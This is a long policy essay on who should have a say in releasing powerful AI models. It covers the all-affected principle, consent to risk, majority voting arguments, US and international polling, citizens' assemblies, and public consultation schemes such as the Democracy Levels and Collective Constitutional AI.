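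Conner's more detailed proposal, in the Center for American Progress article, is that Congress give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. The president would have to disclose each use of it, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress could overrule it. Under this system, the Commerce Department could still have acted within hours on 12 June, but it would later have had to defend the ban before a judge.

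Such a law would give Americans some influence through their elected representatives. It would give much less influence to a Canadian hospital or a French programmer who lost access to Fable 5 that night, because they cannot vote for Congress.

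## Why should the public have a say in release?

The patients of a Canadian hospital that lost access to Fable 5 had no vote at Anthropic either. People who think such patients deserve some say give two kinds of reason, and both arise when a family chooses a care home for a grandmother. The family should ask what she wants because she knows things about herself that they don't, so her answer will help them choose well. They should also ask because it is her life. Even if they could predict her answer perfectly, it would still be wrong to move her without asking.

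Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call these instrumental and non-instrumental reasons. They write about who should choose the values that AI systems follow, but the distinction also applies to release. Evidence that the public chooses badly would defeat an instrumental case for asking it but not a non-instrumental one, though bad enough results could still outweigh a non-instrumental case.

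### Who is affected by a release?

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". They illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Even if every American approved, people in the countries with worse storms would have had no say. Similarly, when a company publishes a model's weights, its decision could affect people everywhere.

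The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. To show how far it could extend, he recalled a Latin American friend who told him, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much there.

In *Democratically Binding* (2011), the philosopher Robert Goodin restates an argument he first made in 2007. If everyone a decision affects should have a vote, nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over, because whom the decision affects depends on what the voters decide. A clinic in Peru, for example, may face new attacks if a developer publishes a model, but may never notice if the developer keeps it back. Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. That means nearly everyone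 on Earth for nearly every decision, and he accepts that the ideal would be a single worldwide democracy. He thinks including people with no stake does no harm, because their votes would be random and cancel out. This seems optimistic for AI, where people with no stake in a release might still vote out of loyalty to an AI company from their own country.

A narrower rule would give a say only to people whom a decision legally binds. The June ban legally bound Anthropic but not a French programmer, who lost the tool he was using. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin explains why a rule based on who is bound and one based on who is affected once covered much the same people. Neighbours used to deal with one another more often, more deeply and on more subjects than they dealt with foreigners, so a state's borders roughly enclosed the people its decisions affected. Japan before Commodore Perry's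 arrival came close to this. Users of a hosted AI model, by contrast, may deal with a company on another continent every working day.

A world referendum on each new model won't happen, but Fung and Gray point out that influence can take weaker forms than a vote, such as a right to speak before the decision or a duty on the decision-maker to study the effects on outsiders. Goodin (2010) adds in *Global democracy* that countries limited their rulers' arbitrary power and made them answer for their actions long before most people could vote. For the Canadian hospital, the equivalent might be published reasons and a right of appeal.

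### The developer's own work and speech

Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to a say in it. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will affect all of them deeply, but they don't get to vote on whom she marries. A developer could similarly argue that its staff built its model and its investors paid for it, so strangers have no more right to vote on whether it is published than the suitors have to vote on the marriage.

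The suitors, however, lose nothing that belonged to them, but a patient whose hospital's systems fail loses something she had a right to keep. A developer can reasonably cite ownership when it refuses people who merely want its product. It can't do so to dismiss people the product endangers, just as the owner of a chemical plant can't cite ownership to dismiss the town downwind. The all-affected principle must therefore also specify which effects count, and for dangerous models the strongest candidate is serious risk.

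Requiring approval before someone publishes model weights raises a free-speech problem, because publishing weights shares information, and free societies are rightly suspicious of anyone who wants to approve information in advance. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the American constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. The US Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), allowing a state to review films before their release only if the censor decided promptly, carried the burden of proof and faced quick review by a judge.

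Protections like these allow public control but affect what form it should take. If citizens voted on one company's model at a time, they could punish a company for being foreign or unpopular. It is safer for the public to help set a general standard, such as how much help with making a pathogen is too much, and for a court to check that officials apply it equally.

### Risk without consent

Someone who points a revolver loaded with one bullet at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger, even if the gun doesn't fire and the stranger never finds out. Releasing a powerful model is much easier to defend because it may do a great deal of good, but it can also expose people to a danger they never agreed to. Tristan Harris, a technology critic quoted in the Daily Maverick, complains that "basically six people are determining the future for eight billion people" without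 their consent.

In medicine, consent belongs to the individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that one patient, who is no expert, can veto a treatment that many experts favour. This works because the treatment mainly affects the patient. If everyone had a veto over the release of an AI model, and one person in a million used that veto, 8,000 people would block every release. Individual vetoes could also block power stations and airports. Partly for this reason, Hansson (2006) argues in *Informed Consent Out of Context* that the medical model does not carry over to engineering projects and other decisions that affect whole groups.

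Withholding a model can also put people at risk without their consent, so "no release" is not automatically the safe default. A woman who dies of a disease that an AI model would have helped to cure did not consent to the delay. If every serious risk required consent, releasing the model and withholding it could both be wrong, leaving no acceptable option.

People already live with many risks they never individually accepted, such as the danger from other drivers. This seems tolerable because most people benefit from roads, the danger is roughly mutual, and public rules limit speed. The risks of releasing an AI model are often less mutual. A developer can earn billions from a model while a hospital with an old scanner bears the risk of a cyberattack, which makes public rules more important.

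Advocates of democracy offer collective authorisation in place of individual consent, in which a body that represents the people at risk accepts the risk on everyone's behalf. This is weaker than individual consent, because someone who votes against a release and loses has not consented to it. But she has had an equal part in the decision, and she can normally try to persuade others to reverse it at the next vote.

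But she doesn't get that chance if the decision is to publish weights. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority for releases that nobody can undo. Goodin notes that democracies already require larger majorities for big decisions, such as changing a constitution.

### Minorities and people not yet born

Suppose a release would save each of 90 people $100 and give each of ten others a 1% chance of losing $50,000. The 90 would outvote the ten. An economist comparing costs and benefits might also approve, since the total expected gain is $9,000 and the total expected loss is $5,000. The ten still have a complaint, because nobody has explained why they should bear the risk so that others can save money.

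In this case the 90 could answer it by paying each of the ten the $500 they expect to lose, and the 90 would still be $4,000 better off in total. Compensation works less well when a person's life is at risk.

Goodin argues that democracy has inherent limits. People count votes because everyone's interests matter, and for the same reason a majority may not neglect a minority's lives, liberty or property, even by a proper vote. On this view, it would be undemocratic to vote to let ten people face a serious danger that the majority could remove with little sacrifice.

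A principle protects the ten only if they can use it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that a poll can miss a threat that only a marginalised group experiences. Quadratic voting, which gives more weight to strong preferences, doesn't solve this, because a hostile majority can have strong preferences too. Cohen and Suzor want people outside an AI company to be able to contest its decisions, which requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers and sources of information the company doesn't control. For example, the owners of the old scanner might lose a vote and then win in court.

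People who are not yet born cannot vote or sue. Parents look after their children's interests fairly well, but Goodin doubts that anyone can feel a special responsibility for hundreds of descendants three centuries away. He suggests that a law could specify duties to future generations and appoint a commissioner to complain when the government breaks them. A majority could abolish the post, though he thinks doing so would be undemocratic.

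Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that the problem exists, because he thinks people alive now cannot affect those who will live several generations later. One reason to agree comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A large decision changes who meets whom and which children are born, so someone born in 2300 might never have existed if an earlier generation had chosen differently. That makes it hard to say the choice left her worse off. But this puzzle is a weak excuse for recklessness with AI. A pandemic in 2035 would kill people alive today, and most of their children would be born whatever any AI company decides next month. Future people also gain nothing if a company decides alone, since they have no seat on its board.

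### Fair procedures for reasonable disagreements

A father whose daughter has a rare disease and a nurse who worked through the last pandemic both accept the same estimate that a new model would bring a treatment for her disease two years sooner and has a one-in-1,000 chance of helping someone start an outbreak. The father would release the model and the nurse would not, and neither has made a mistake. A virologist could improve the estimate, but her training gives her no special authority to decide how much risk of an outbreak is acceptable to treat a sick child two years sooner.

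*Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) argues for combining expert and public decision-making, but first sets out the case for leaving decisions to experts. On this view, scientists establish facts by testing rather than voting, experts know more than the public, and democratic debate is slow. Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' knowledge took precedence over public opinion in decisions about lockdowns. But the example also shows a limit of expertise, since epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent but could not work out from their data how many prevented infections would justify a lost term of school.

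According to Steingrüber and Baum, decision-makers can't justify imposing an answer to a moral question just by saying it is right, because reasonable people disagree about the answer and some doubt that there is a single right one. A fair procedure can provide the justification instead. The nurse can accept a release she voted against because the rules gave her view the same weight as the father's.

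Experts could try to fill the gap without a vote. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which treats moral views somewhat like uncertain forecasts. Suppose an official gives 60% weight to a view on which a release is worth +10 and 40% to a view on which it is worth −20. The result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the official holds the model back. With weights of 70% and 30%, the result would be +1 and the official would release it. The rule is a sensible way for one person to handle doubt, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the father and the nurse would disagree about those too.

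Supporters of democracy face the same problem. A vote has rules too, and people can reasonably dispute who may take part, who sets the agenda and how large a majority is enough. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, because a procedure nobody has justified cannot justify its results. There may be no complete answer. Still, a chief executive's private decision is also a procedure, and it is much harder to justify to the nurse than one in which she counts equally.

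The case for a public decision is stronger for the release of a dangerous model than for most choices about how a model behaves, because people can't protect themselves from a pandemic by switching to another model. They often can switch if they dislike how an assistant behaves. Steingrüber and Baum argue that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce its user if he can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop. For choices like this, having many models to choose from could serve some of the purposes that supporters of democratic control want a vote to serve.

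Legitimacy also has practical value. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully, and notes that rulers without it must rely on surveillance and force. He objects to companies writing their models' principles alone, because they are asking the public to trust them with political choices. He proposes that citizens draft principles that every frontier model in their country must follow. A government cannot watch every computer, so a limit on open weights would be easier to enforce if programmers thought it came from a fair process.

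### Don't elected governments already do this?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing institutions, uses so many resources that it creates injustice, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that inspire it.

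According to Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Himmelreich accepts that coercive power and pervasive effects on people's lives call for democratic legitimation, but he thinks AI has pervasive effects only as part of institutions that already have power. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that search engines and social networks could not have their present influence without their algorithms. In the case of release, one can also reply that a frontier developer is itself a powerful institution, and that its decision to publish a model can affect people who have never dealt with it.

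A better objection is that public consultation overlaps with what elected governments already do. Voters elect governments, governments pass laws on fraud, product safety and exports, and officials enforce them. An elected government has a much stronger claim to speak for the public than 200 volunteers in an online consultation.

But elections give voters only imprecise control over AI. A voter who likes a party's health policy and dislikes its AI policy has one vote to cover both. Officials also make many decisions that no politician has considered. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants developed algorithms without a policy choice by elected leaders. Elections provide democratic control only if voters can find out what their government did and why. When the US government shut down Fable 5, it published no evidence that voters could use to judge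 whether it had been right.

Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of adding more direct participation, and this remedy fits the case well. For frontier models, it could mean published standards, reasons for each restriction and oversight by elected legislators. Someone who agrees might still add a public panel on how much risk to accept, but the panel would advise or instruct a government without replacing it.

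Himmelreich worries that the people with the least power also have the least time, money and freedom to organise, so participation can give more influence to people who are already well off. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that this is a danger, and suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who cannot reasonably take part. Participation also takes fewer resources if the public deals with a few standards for frontier models instead of every app. Himmelreich's last objection is strongest against using participation as a cure-all. If a hiring program rejects a worker because of her race, she needs someone to enforce the law against discrimination, and taking part in a workshop does not replace that enforcement.

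In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI as misconceptions, but accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

### Are many heads better than a few?

The French mathematician Condorcet supplied the best-known instrumental argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each person has a probability *p* of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability of exactly *k* correct votes is

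C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*)

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 101. Adding this up for every *k* from 51 to 101 gives the probability of a correct majority. If each voter is right 55% of the time, it is about 84%. If each is right only 45% of the time, it falls to about 16%.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
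|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | Less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% | More than 99.9% |

So a large group is almost certain to be right if its members are slightly well-informed, and almost certain to be wrong if they are slightly misinformed.

AI risk probably does not meet the conditions. "Is the risk worth taking?" may have no correct answer, unlike "Will this model help criminals break into hospitals within a year?" Steingrüber and Baum point out that people cannot consistently defend democracy both because moral questions may have no correct answer and because voters are good at finding it.

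Voters' errors are not independent either, because people read the same headlines and may ask the same chatbots. If all 101 voters copied the same commentator on half of all questions, and that commentator was also right 55% of the time, the chance of a correct majority would drop from 84% to about 70%.

No one knows whether ordinary people would be right more than half the time about a danger that has never occurred. Ter-Minassian writes that the public hears both exaggerated threats and unrealistic optimism about AI, and either could make most voters wrong more often than right. Experts also have little track record of judging unprecedented disasters.

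Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would apply to experts too. Eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority about 92% of the time. Matching them would take about 200 voters who are each right 55% of the time. That isn't many voters, but the theorem alone still gives no reason to prefer the public.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies on a different mechanism in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that people who think differently can together find solutions that equally clever people who think alike would miss. One of her examples is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors with different backgrounds each notice something about the evidence that the others missed. The mathematical work behind this idea, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, assumes among other things that everyone involved has some skill at the problem and can recognise a better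 solution when they see it.

Landemore's argument fits AI release better than Condorcet's does. A developer's security team may know every test the model has failed and still not know that a rural hospital restarts its scanner by hand twice a week. A technician there could tell them. Diversity helps more with finding dangers and uses the developer never considered than with estimating a probability once everyone knows what to estimate. The argument also supports listening to the technician more clearly than giving her a vote, because a company could collect her information and still make the decision itself.

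In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that the public is poorly equipped to make political decisions. He says most voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn, since one vote almost never changes a result. He compares the electorate to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. The defendant would have no duty to accept the verdict, and Brennan thinks people likewise have a right not to be subject to incompetent political decisions. He is willing to consider epistocracy, a system that gives knowledgeable citizens more political power.

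This turns the argument from consent against careless voting. If it is wrong to impose a serious risk on people without asking them, it may also be wrong to impose one through a careless vote. Brennan's criticism would be justified if a snap referendum decided whether to publish a model's weights.

The criticism is weaker against a small group of citizens who have weeks to study one question, because each of them has a real chance of changing the result and so a reason to learn. The public's competence should also be compared with that of the alternatives. A developer's leaders know far more about their model than the public does, but they stand to profit from its release, and a jury paid for every acquittal would not be competent either, however well it understood the evidence. Independent experts avoid that conflict of interest, but someone would still have to choose them, and the father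 and the nurse would have no reason to defer to them on how much danger is worth accepting.

All this suggests that experts could estimate what a model can do, while citizens decide what level of risk is acceptable. Steingrüber and Baum also expect some mixture like this to work best, though they leave open how to combine the parts. These roles overlap, because an expert who decides which harms to measure has already made part of the value judgement. Citizens would therefore need to be able to question the experts' choice of tests as well as hear the results.

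### A say for its own sake

Wielinga and Buijsman argue that people should have a voice even when it doesn't improve the result, because those who decide for others should treat them as equals. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups left it unchanged. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect.

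This could mean that people value having a say in itself. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may instead have learned, by trying the alternatives, that the original division was the best available. Either way, the experiment measured whether people felt fairly treated, and a company could produce that feeling with a consultation it intended to ignore. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore require decision-makers not only to let people speak, but also to be willing to consider what they say and to give it due weight.

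The public may also lose something when experts decide everything. Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that rule by the knowledgeable would deny peoples the chance for collective moral achievement. If a country handled powerful AI wisely because a committee told it to, its citizens would benefit but could take little credit for the choice.

When the danger is extreme, it is hard to say how much safety people should give up for these goods. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons start from John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would also care greatly about preventing a catastrophe that could end humanity, and that democracy may not always be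 the best way to prevent one. If a closed committee really could halve the chance of extinction, most people would probably accept a smaller say in AI policy.

But it is just as doubtful that a closed committee would do better. Its members could be wrong, or come to serve the companies they oversee, and outsiders would have more trouble finding out. Before handing release decisions to such a committee, the public would need evidence that it reduces the danger, and a way to dismiss it if it doesn't.

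## What do people want when they are asked?

Americans want somebody to control AI, but they don't much trust anyone to do it. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic's survey series, the Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI. State and local governments got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%.

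Yet 71% wanted the government involved in the development and regulation of AI. The two answers are compatible, since a driver who distrusts the police may still want speed limits. "Involved" could also include a minimal role. When Anthropic asked about eight areas separately, a majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two, privacy and child safety.

Anthropic has a stake in the subject, and it presented the results alongside its own proposal for mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous models. But the 15% figure is unfavorable to AI companies, and pollsters without that stake get similar answers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More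 Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), independent experts also came first when people were asked whom they trusted to regulate AI. It's less clear whom people had in mind as experts, since one person may picture a university professor and another a safety campaigner.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for the news site Semafor. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people would side with the billionaires, and fewer respondents might have chosen the public if the pollster had offered independent experts as the alternative.

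The poll's sponsor was a new non-profit called Who Decides. Its founder, Alex Bores, co-wrote New York's frontier AI law and then lost a race for Congress in which a campaign group backed by AI investors spent more than $7.6 million against him, according to *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026). The poll also found that voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, which Bores can't have wanted.

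That ranking matters because politicians can safely ignore what a majority wants if those people vote based on other issues. Gioino compares AI with gun laws. Most Americans have long wanted stricter gun laws, but Congress has rarely acted.

### Rules in general

Most Americans want more control over AI, regardless of who pays for the poll. Universities ran two of the polls in the table: Quinnipiac's and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). The polling company Verasight published *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC run AP-NORC (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) is the source for the AP-NORC results.

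| Poll | Sample and date | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adults, February–March 2026 | Government regulation of AI so far | 65% "too little" |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, July 2026 | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support |
| Verasight | The same | Federal power to block a risky system | 80% support |
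| AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Amount of AI regulation | 66% more, 12% less |

Given these answers, the public very likely doesn't want developers left alone, and it doesn't seem to want them writing their own rules either. In Verasight's poll, 43% said industry-drafted regulations are mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% said they are mainly meant to protect the public.

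Views on a particular release are much harder to infer from these answers. Someone who wants the government to be able to block risky systems could still think that the June order against Fable 5 was a mistake. People who want independent safety standards could disagree about whether a model that meets them should go to everyone or only to hospitals and power companies.

### What the alternative does to the answer

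The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that according to TIME advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, ran a test of wording for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June and had them choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
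| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Required government review before release, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Safety standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |

Support for a ban depended on the alternative. The same voters, polled on the same days, gave a ban 63% support against no regulation and 21% against mandatory standards. A campaigner could accurately quote the first number and a company the second. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, concluded from dozens of polls that American voters "support aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI", but this groups together two policies that the voters above treated very differently.

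People also answer differently when a question spells out the downside of caution. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters told Fox News that they preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). The following September, Politico asked whether it would be acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Respondents were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Opinion may have changed in those nine months, but Politico's question also made the risk of slowing down more explicit.

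Some poll questions combine two issues. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. Someone who objects only to a data centre planned near her home might support that pause, so her answer is weak evidence that she opposes releasing a model.

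### Open weights and restricted access

Pollsters have rarely asked about open weights, and the clearest question dates back to September 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. Of those voters, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it, and 30% did neither. The institute simplified the question because it thought most people wouldn't know what weights are. It was probably right, so many respondents may not have known that a developer can't take published weights back, or that people can run them without depending on a company.

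People who know what weights are tend to lean the other way. When the US government invited written comments on open models, the comments overwhelmingly favoured keeping them available, according to Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*. Most of the organisations that wanted severe restrictions were non-profits focused on AI safety. The people who write such comments often build, study or sell software, so they know more than the average voter and have more at stake. Neither they nor average voters can represent an informed public.

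The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN got an even more lopsided result in July 2026. *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026) reports that 89.6% of participants agreed that AI models can develop quickly only through open use, and 82.1% thought that restricting open models or foreign AI companies in the name of national security or intellectual property harms AI as a whole. CGTN posted the poll on its own websites in five languages, and 4,717 people answered within 24 hours. Because these respondents already follow the broadcaster, the poll isn't more reliable for having more than four times as many respondents as the AI Policy Institute's June poll. CGTN also asked about open models during a dispute over American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, some of which publish the best open weights.

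Two questions in the American polls are closer to the issue of restricted access. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between keeping powerful AI out of the hands of America's enemies and giving developers freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public. In January 2025, voters preferred the first option by 52% to 27% (AI Policy Institute, 2025). In *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), they preferred it by 71% to 17%, but by then that option also included maintaining "America's strategic advantage". Nobody can tell how much of the change came from the new wording. The question also leaves out people who are neither enemies nor developers, such as the staff of a Canadian hospital.

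The other question concerned a dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic was refusing to let the American military use its models for some purposes. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that, of 1,976 adults polled, 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 29% thought they should have to give the military full access. So people who trust AI companies very little may still side with one when the alternative is unrestricted military use. However, the dispute was about what one customer could do with a model, not about who should have access to it.

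Participants in these polls, and in the deliberations at Stanford, in Switzerland and in the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, were not asked about actual release decisions. Examples would be whether Anthropic should offer Mythos to 50 organisations or to everyone, and whether Moonshot should publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The closest finding is that voters preferred required to voluntary review before release when asked eight days after President Trump signed an order that made review voluntary. That preference concerns procedure rather than a particular release, and only half of voters aged 18 to 34 shared it.

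### Outside the United States

American polls are weak evidence of what people elsewhere want, although a release can affect people anywhere. In June 2026 the polling company Public First questioned 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability but trusted China less (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). These results may help predict whose models a country would accept, but they don't establish who should decide about those models.

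There is least evidence about what people in poorer countries want. People in Brazil and India have taken part in consultations involving AI companies, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* and *People Shaping AI*, but these were about how chatbots and AI agents should behave. People in poorer countries may not share American priorities. Someone who lives more than a day's travel from a doctor might accept more risk for a model that gives medical advice. She might also want more caution, because her country would have fewer people to repair a hospital's computers after a cyberattack.

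### What people concluded after deliberating

Most poll respondents have a few seconds to think about each question. A deliberative poll measures opinion before and after a random sample has studied and discussed an issue, and the best ones also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. Suppose support for a law rises from 40% to 55% among participants, and from 40% to 48% in the control group because of something in the news. Then deliberation probably accounts for only about 7 of the 15 points.

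Stanford University used this design in October 2025. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from its Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Even with perfectly random samples, the margins of error for the participants would be about 7 and 14 percentage points, so anything but a large change in opinion could be due to chance, especially in Colorado.

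The topic participants discussed limits what we can learn about releasing AI more than the numbers do. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The organisers left out generative AI, the kind that includes Claude and Kimi. Colorado has since narrowed the law. Companies that use such algorithms no longer have to do a long impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

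The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI had a similar focus. Its organisers randomly chose 40 adults from 21 states, who met by video for eight days and questioned eight experts. The participants considered systems built on search histories, health records, images of faces and government data. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) reports that participants blamed users who misuse AI, but more of them wanted to hold developers and the organisations that deploy it responsible for harm. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was responsible in each case.

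That conclusion has some bearing on release, because a developer that publishes weights can blame a crime on the criminal who used them, and these participants might not have fully accepted that argument. But they weren't thinking about a model that anyone can copy, and holding a developer responsible after an attack is different from stopping a release beforehand.

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and agreed on 20 proposals about AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists "Democratize access to AI" as part of one of their five main issues. Under that heading, the residents asked for public education, pools of experts to give advice, and more money for sports clubs, theatre and scouts, so that people would not spend all their time with machines. Elsewhere they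 also asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a task force against cybercrime, and none of these requests requires open weights.

The assembly's participants also asked for lasting public funding for AI research. Their examples included EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss open language model that EPFL helped to build. EPFL hosted the assembly, so it stood to gain from this proposal. An EPFL professor had also given the introductory talk, which covered open models and Swiss projects. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel pushed, but they might have thought of other examples if someone else had introduced the subject.

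By the end of the assembly, participants on average saw AI more favourably than before, so deliberation doesn't always make people more afraid of AI. But the assembly had no control group, and nobody knows what its members would have thought after four days discussing pathogens and power grids.

Ordinary Swiss residents had different priorities. In a survey before the assembly, 734 people could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Protecting privacy received 36.4% of the answers, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI 21.3%, and equitable access 5.2%. People who didn't choose equitable access may still have supported it, since most of them already used AI tools and people seldom list something they have among their top two demands.

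The same survey shows that people can want a say without wanting to take part. Seventy per cent wanted public authorities to set strict limits on AI development, but only 24% were willing to spend four days discussing it. The organisers had posted 7,000 invitations to get those 177 volunteers, or about one for every 40 letters. Some people may have been too busy, and the organisers thought that short deadlines and a technical subject had put others off. An assembly can still go ahead, since it needs only a few dozen members, and people who stay at home may be happy for others like them to do the work.

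It is hard to make sure that the others really are like them. Volunteers were more likely to have a degree than the people who answered the survey (49% compared with 44%) and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers used a weighted lottery to correct for some of this, and the share with a degree fell to 37.5% in the final group. A lottery can balance age, sex and education because the organisers know those things about each volunteer, but it can't correct for the views of the roughly 6,300 people who never wrote back.

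## What has public consultation on AI changed so far?

AI companies have consulted the public several times since 2023, and the US government has asked for views on open weights. When judging these exercises, it helps to know what the sponsor was obliged to do with the answers. A company may learn a lot from asking a thousand people for advice, but if it can ignore that advice, it keeps all its power to decide.

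*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale called the Democracy Levels, inspired partly by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At each level, a company or government hands over more of a decision, as a driver hands over more of the driving. The table applies the levels to the release of a new model.

| Level | What the public does | Example |
|---|---|---|
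| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel gives advice, which the company can ignore |
| 2 | Writes the decision | The panel's release standard takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the panel's standard if that is legal and technically possible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that the company cannot avoid by not asking | The company must call a panel whenever a model reaches a set score on a hacking test |
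| 5 | Controls the process too | Public bodies that check one another also decide when panels meet and how they work |

One company can be at different levels for different decisions, and a binding decision can have an expiry date. A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process may commit everyone to a poor decision if the participants are badly informed or unlike the public. A process can also have power without being representative. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts because they bind the company, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

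### A thousand people write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a list of principles it calls a constitution. During training, a model compares two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, for example by being less threatening. Anthropic's staff put together the original list. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to let the public guide new technology, invited about 1,000 American adults to write another.

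Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the organisers used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 votes per person. The organisers tried to match the country in age, gender, income and region, but not in familiarity with AI. Some people in pilots had submitted confused or off-topic statements, so the organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

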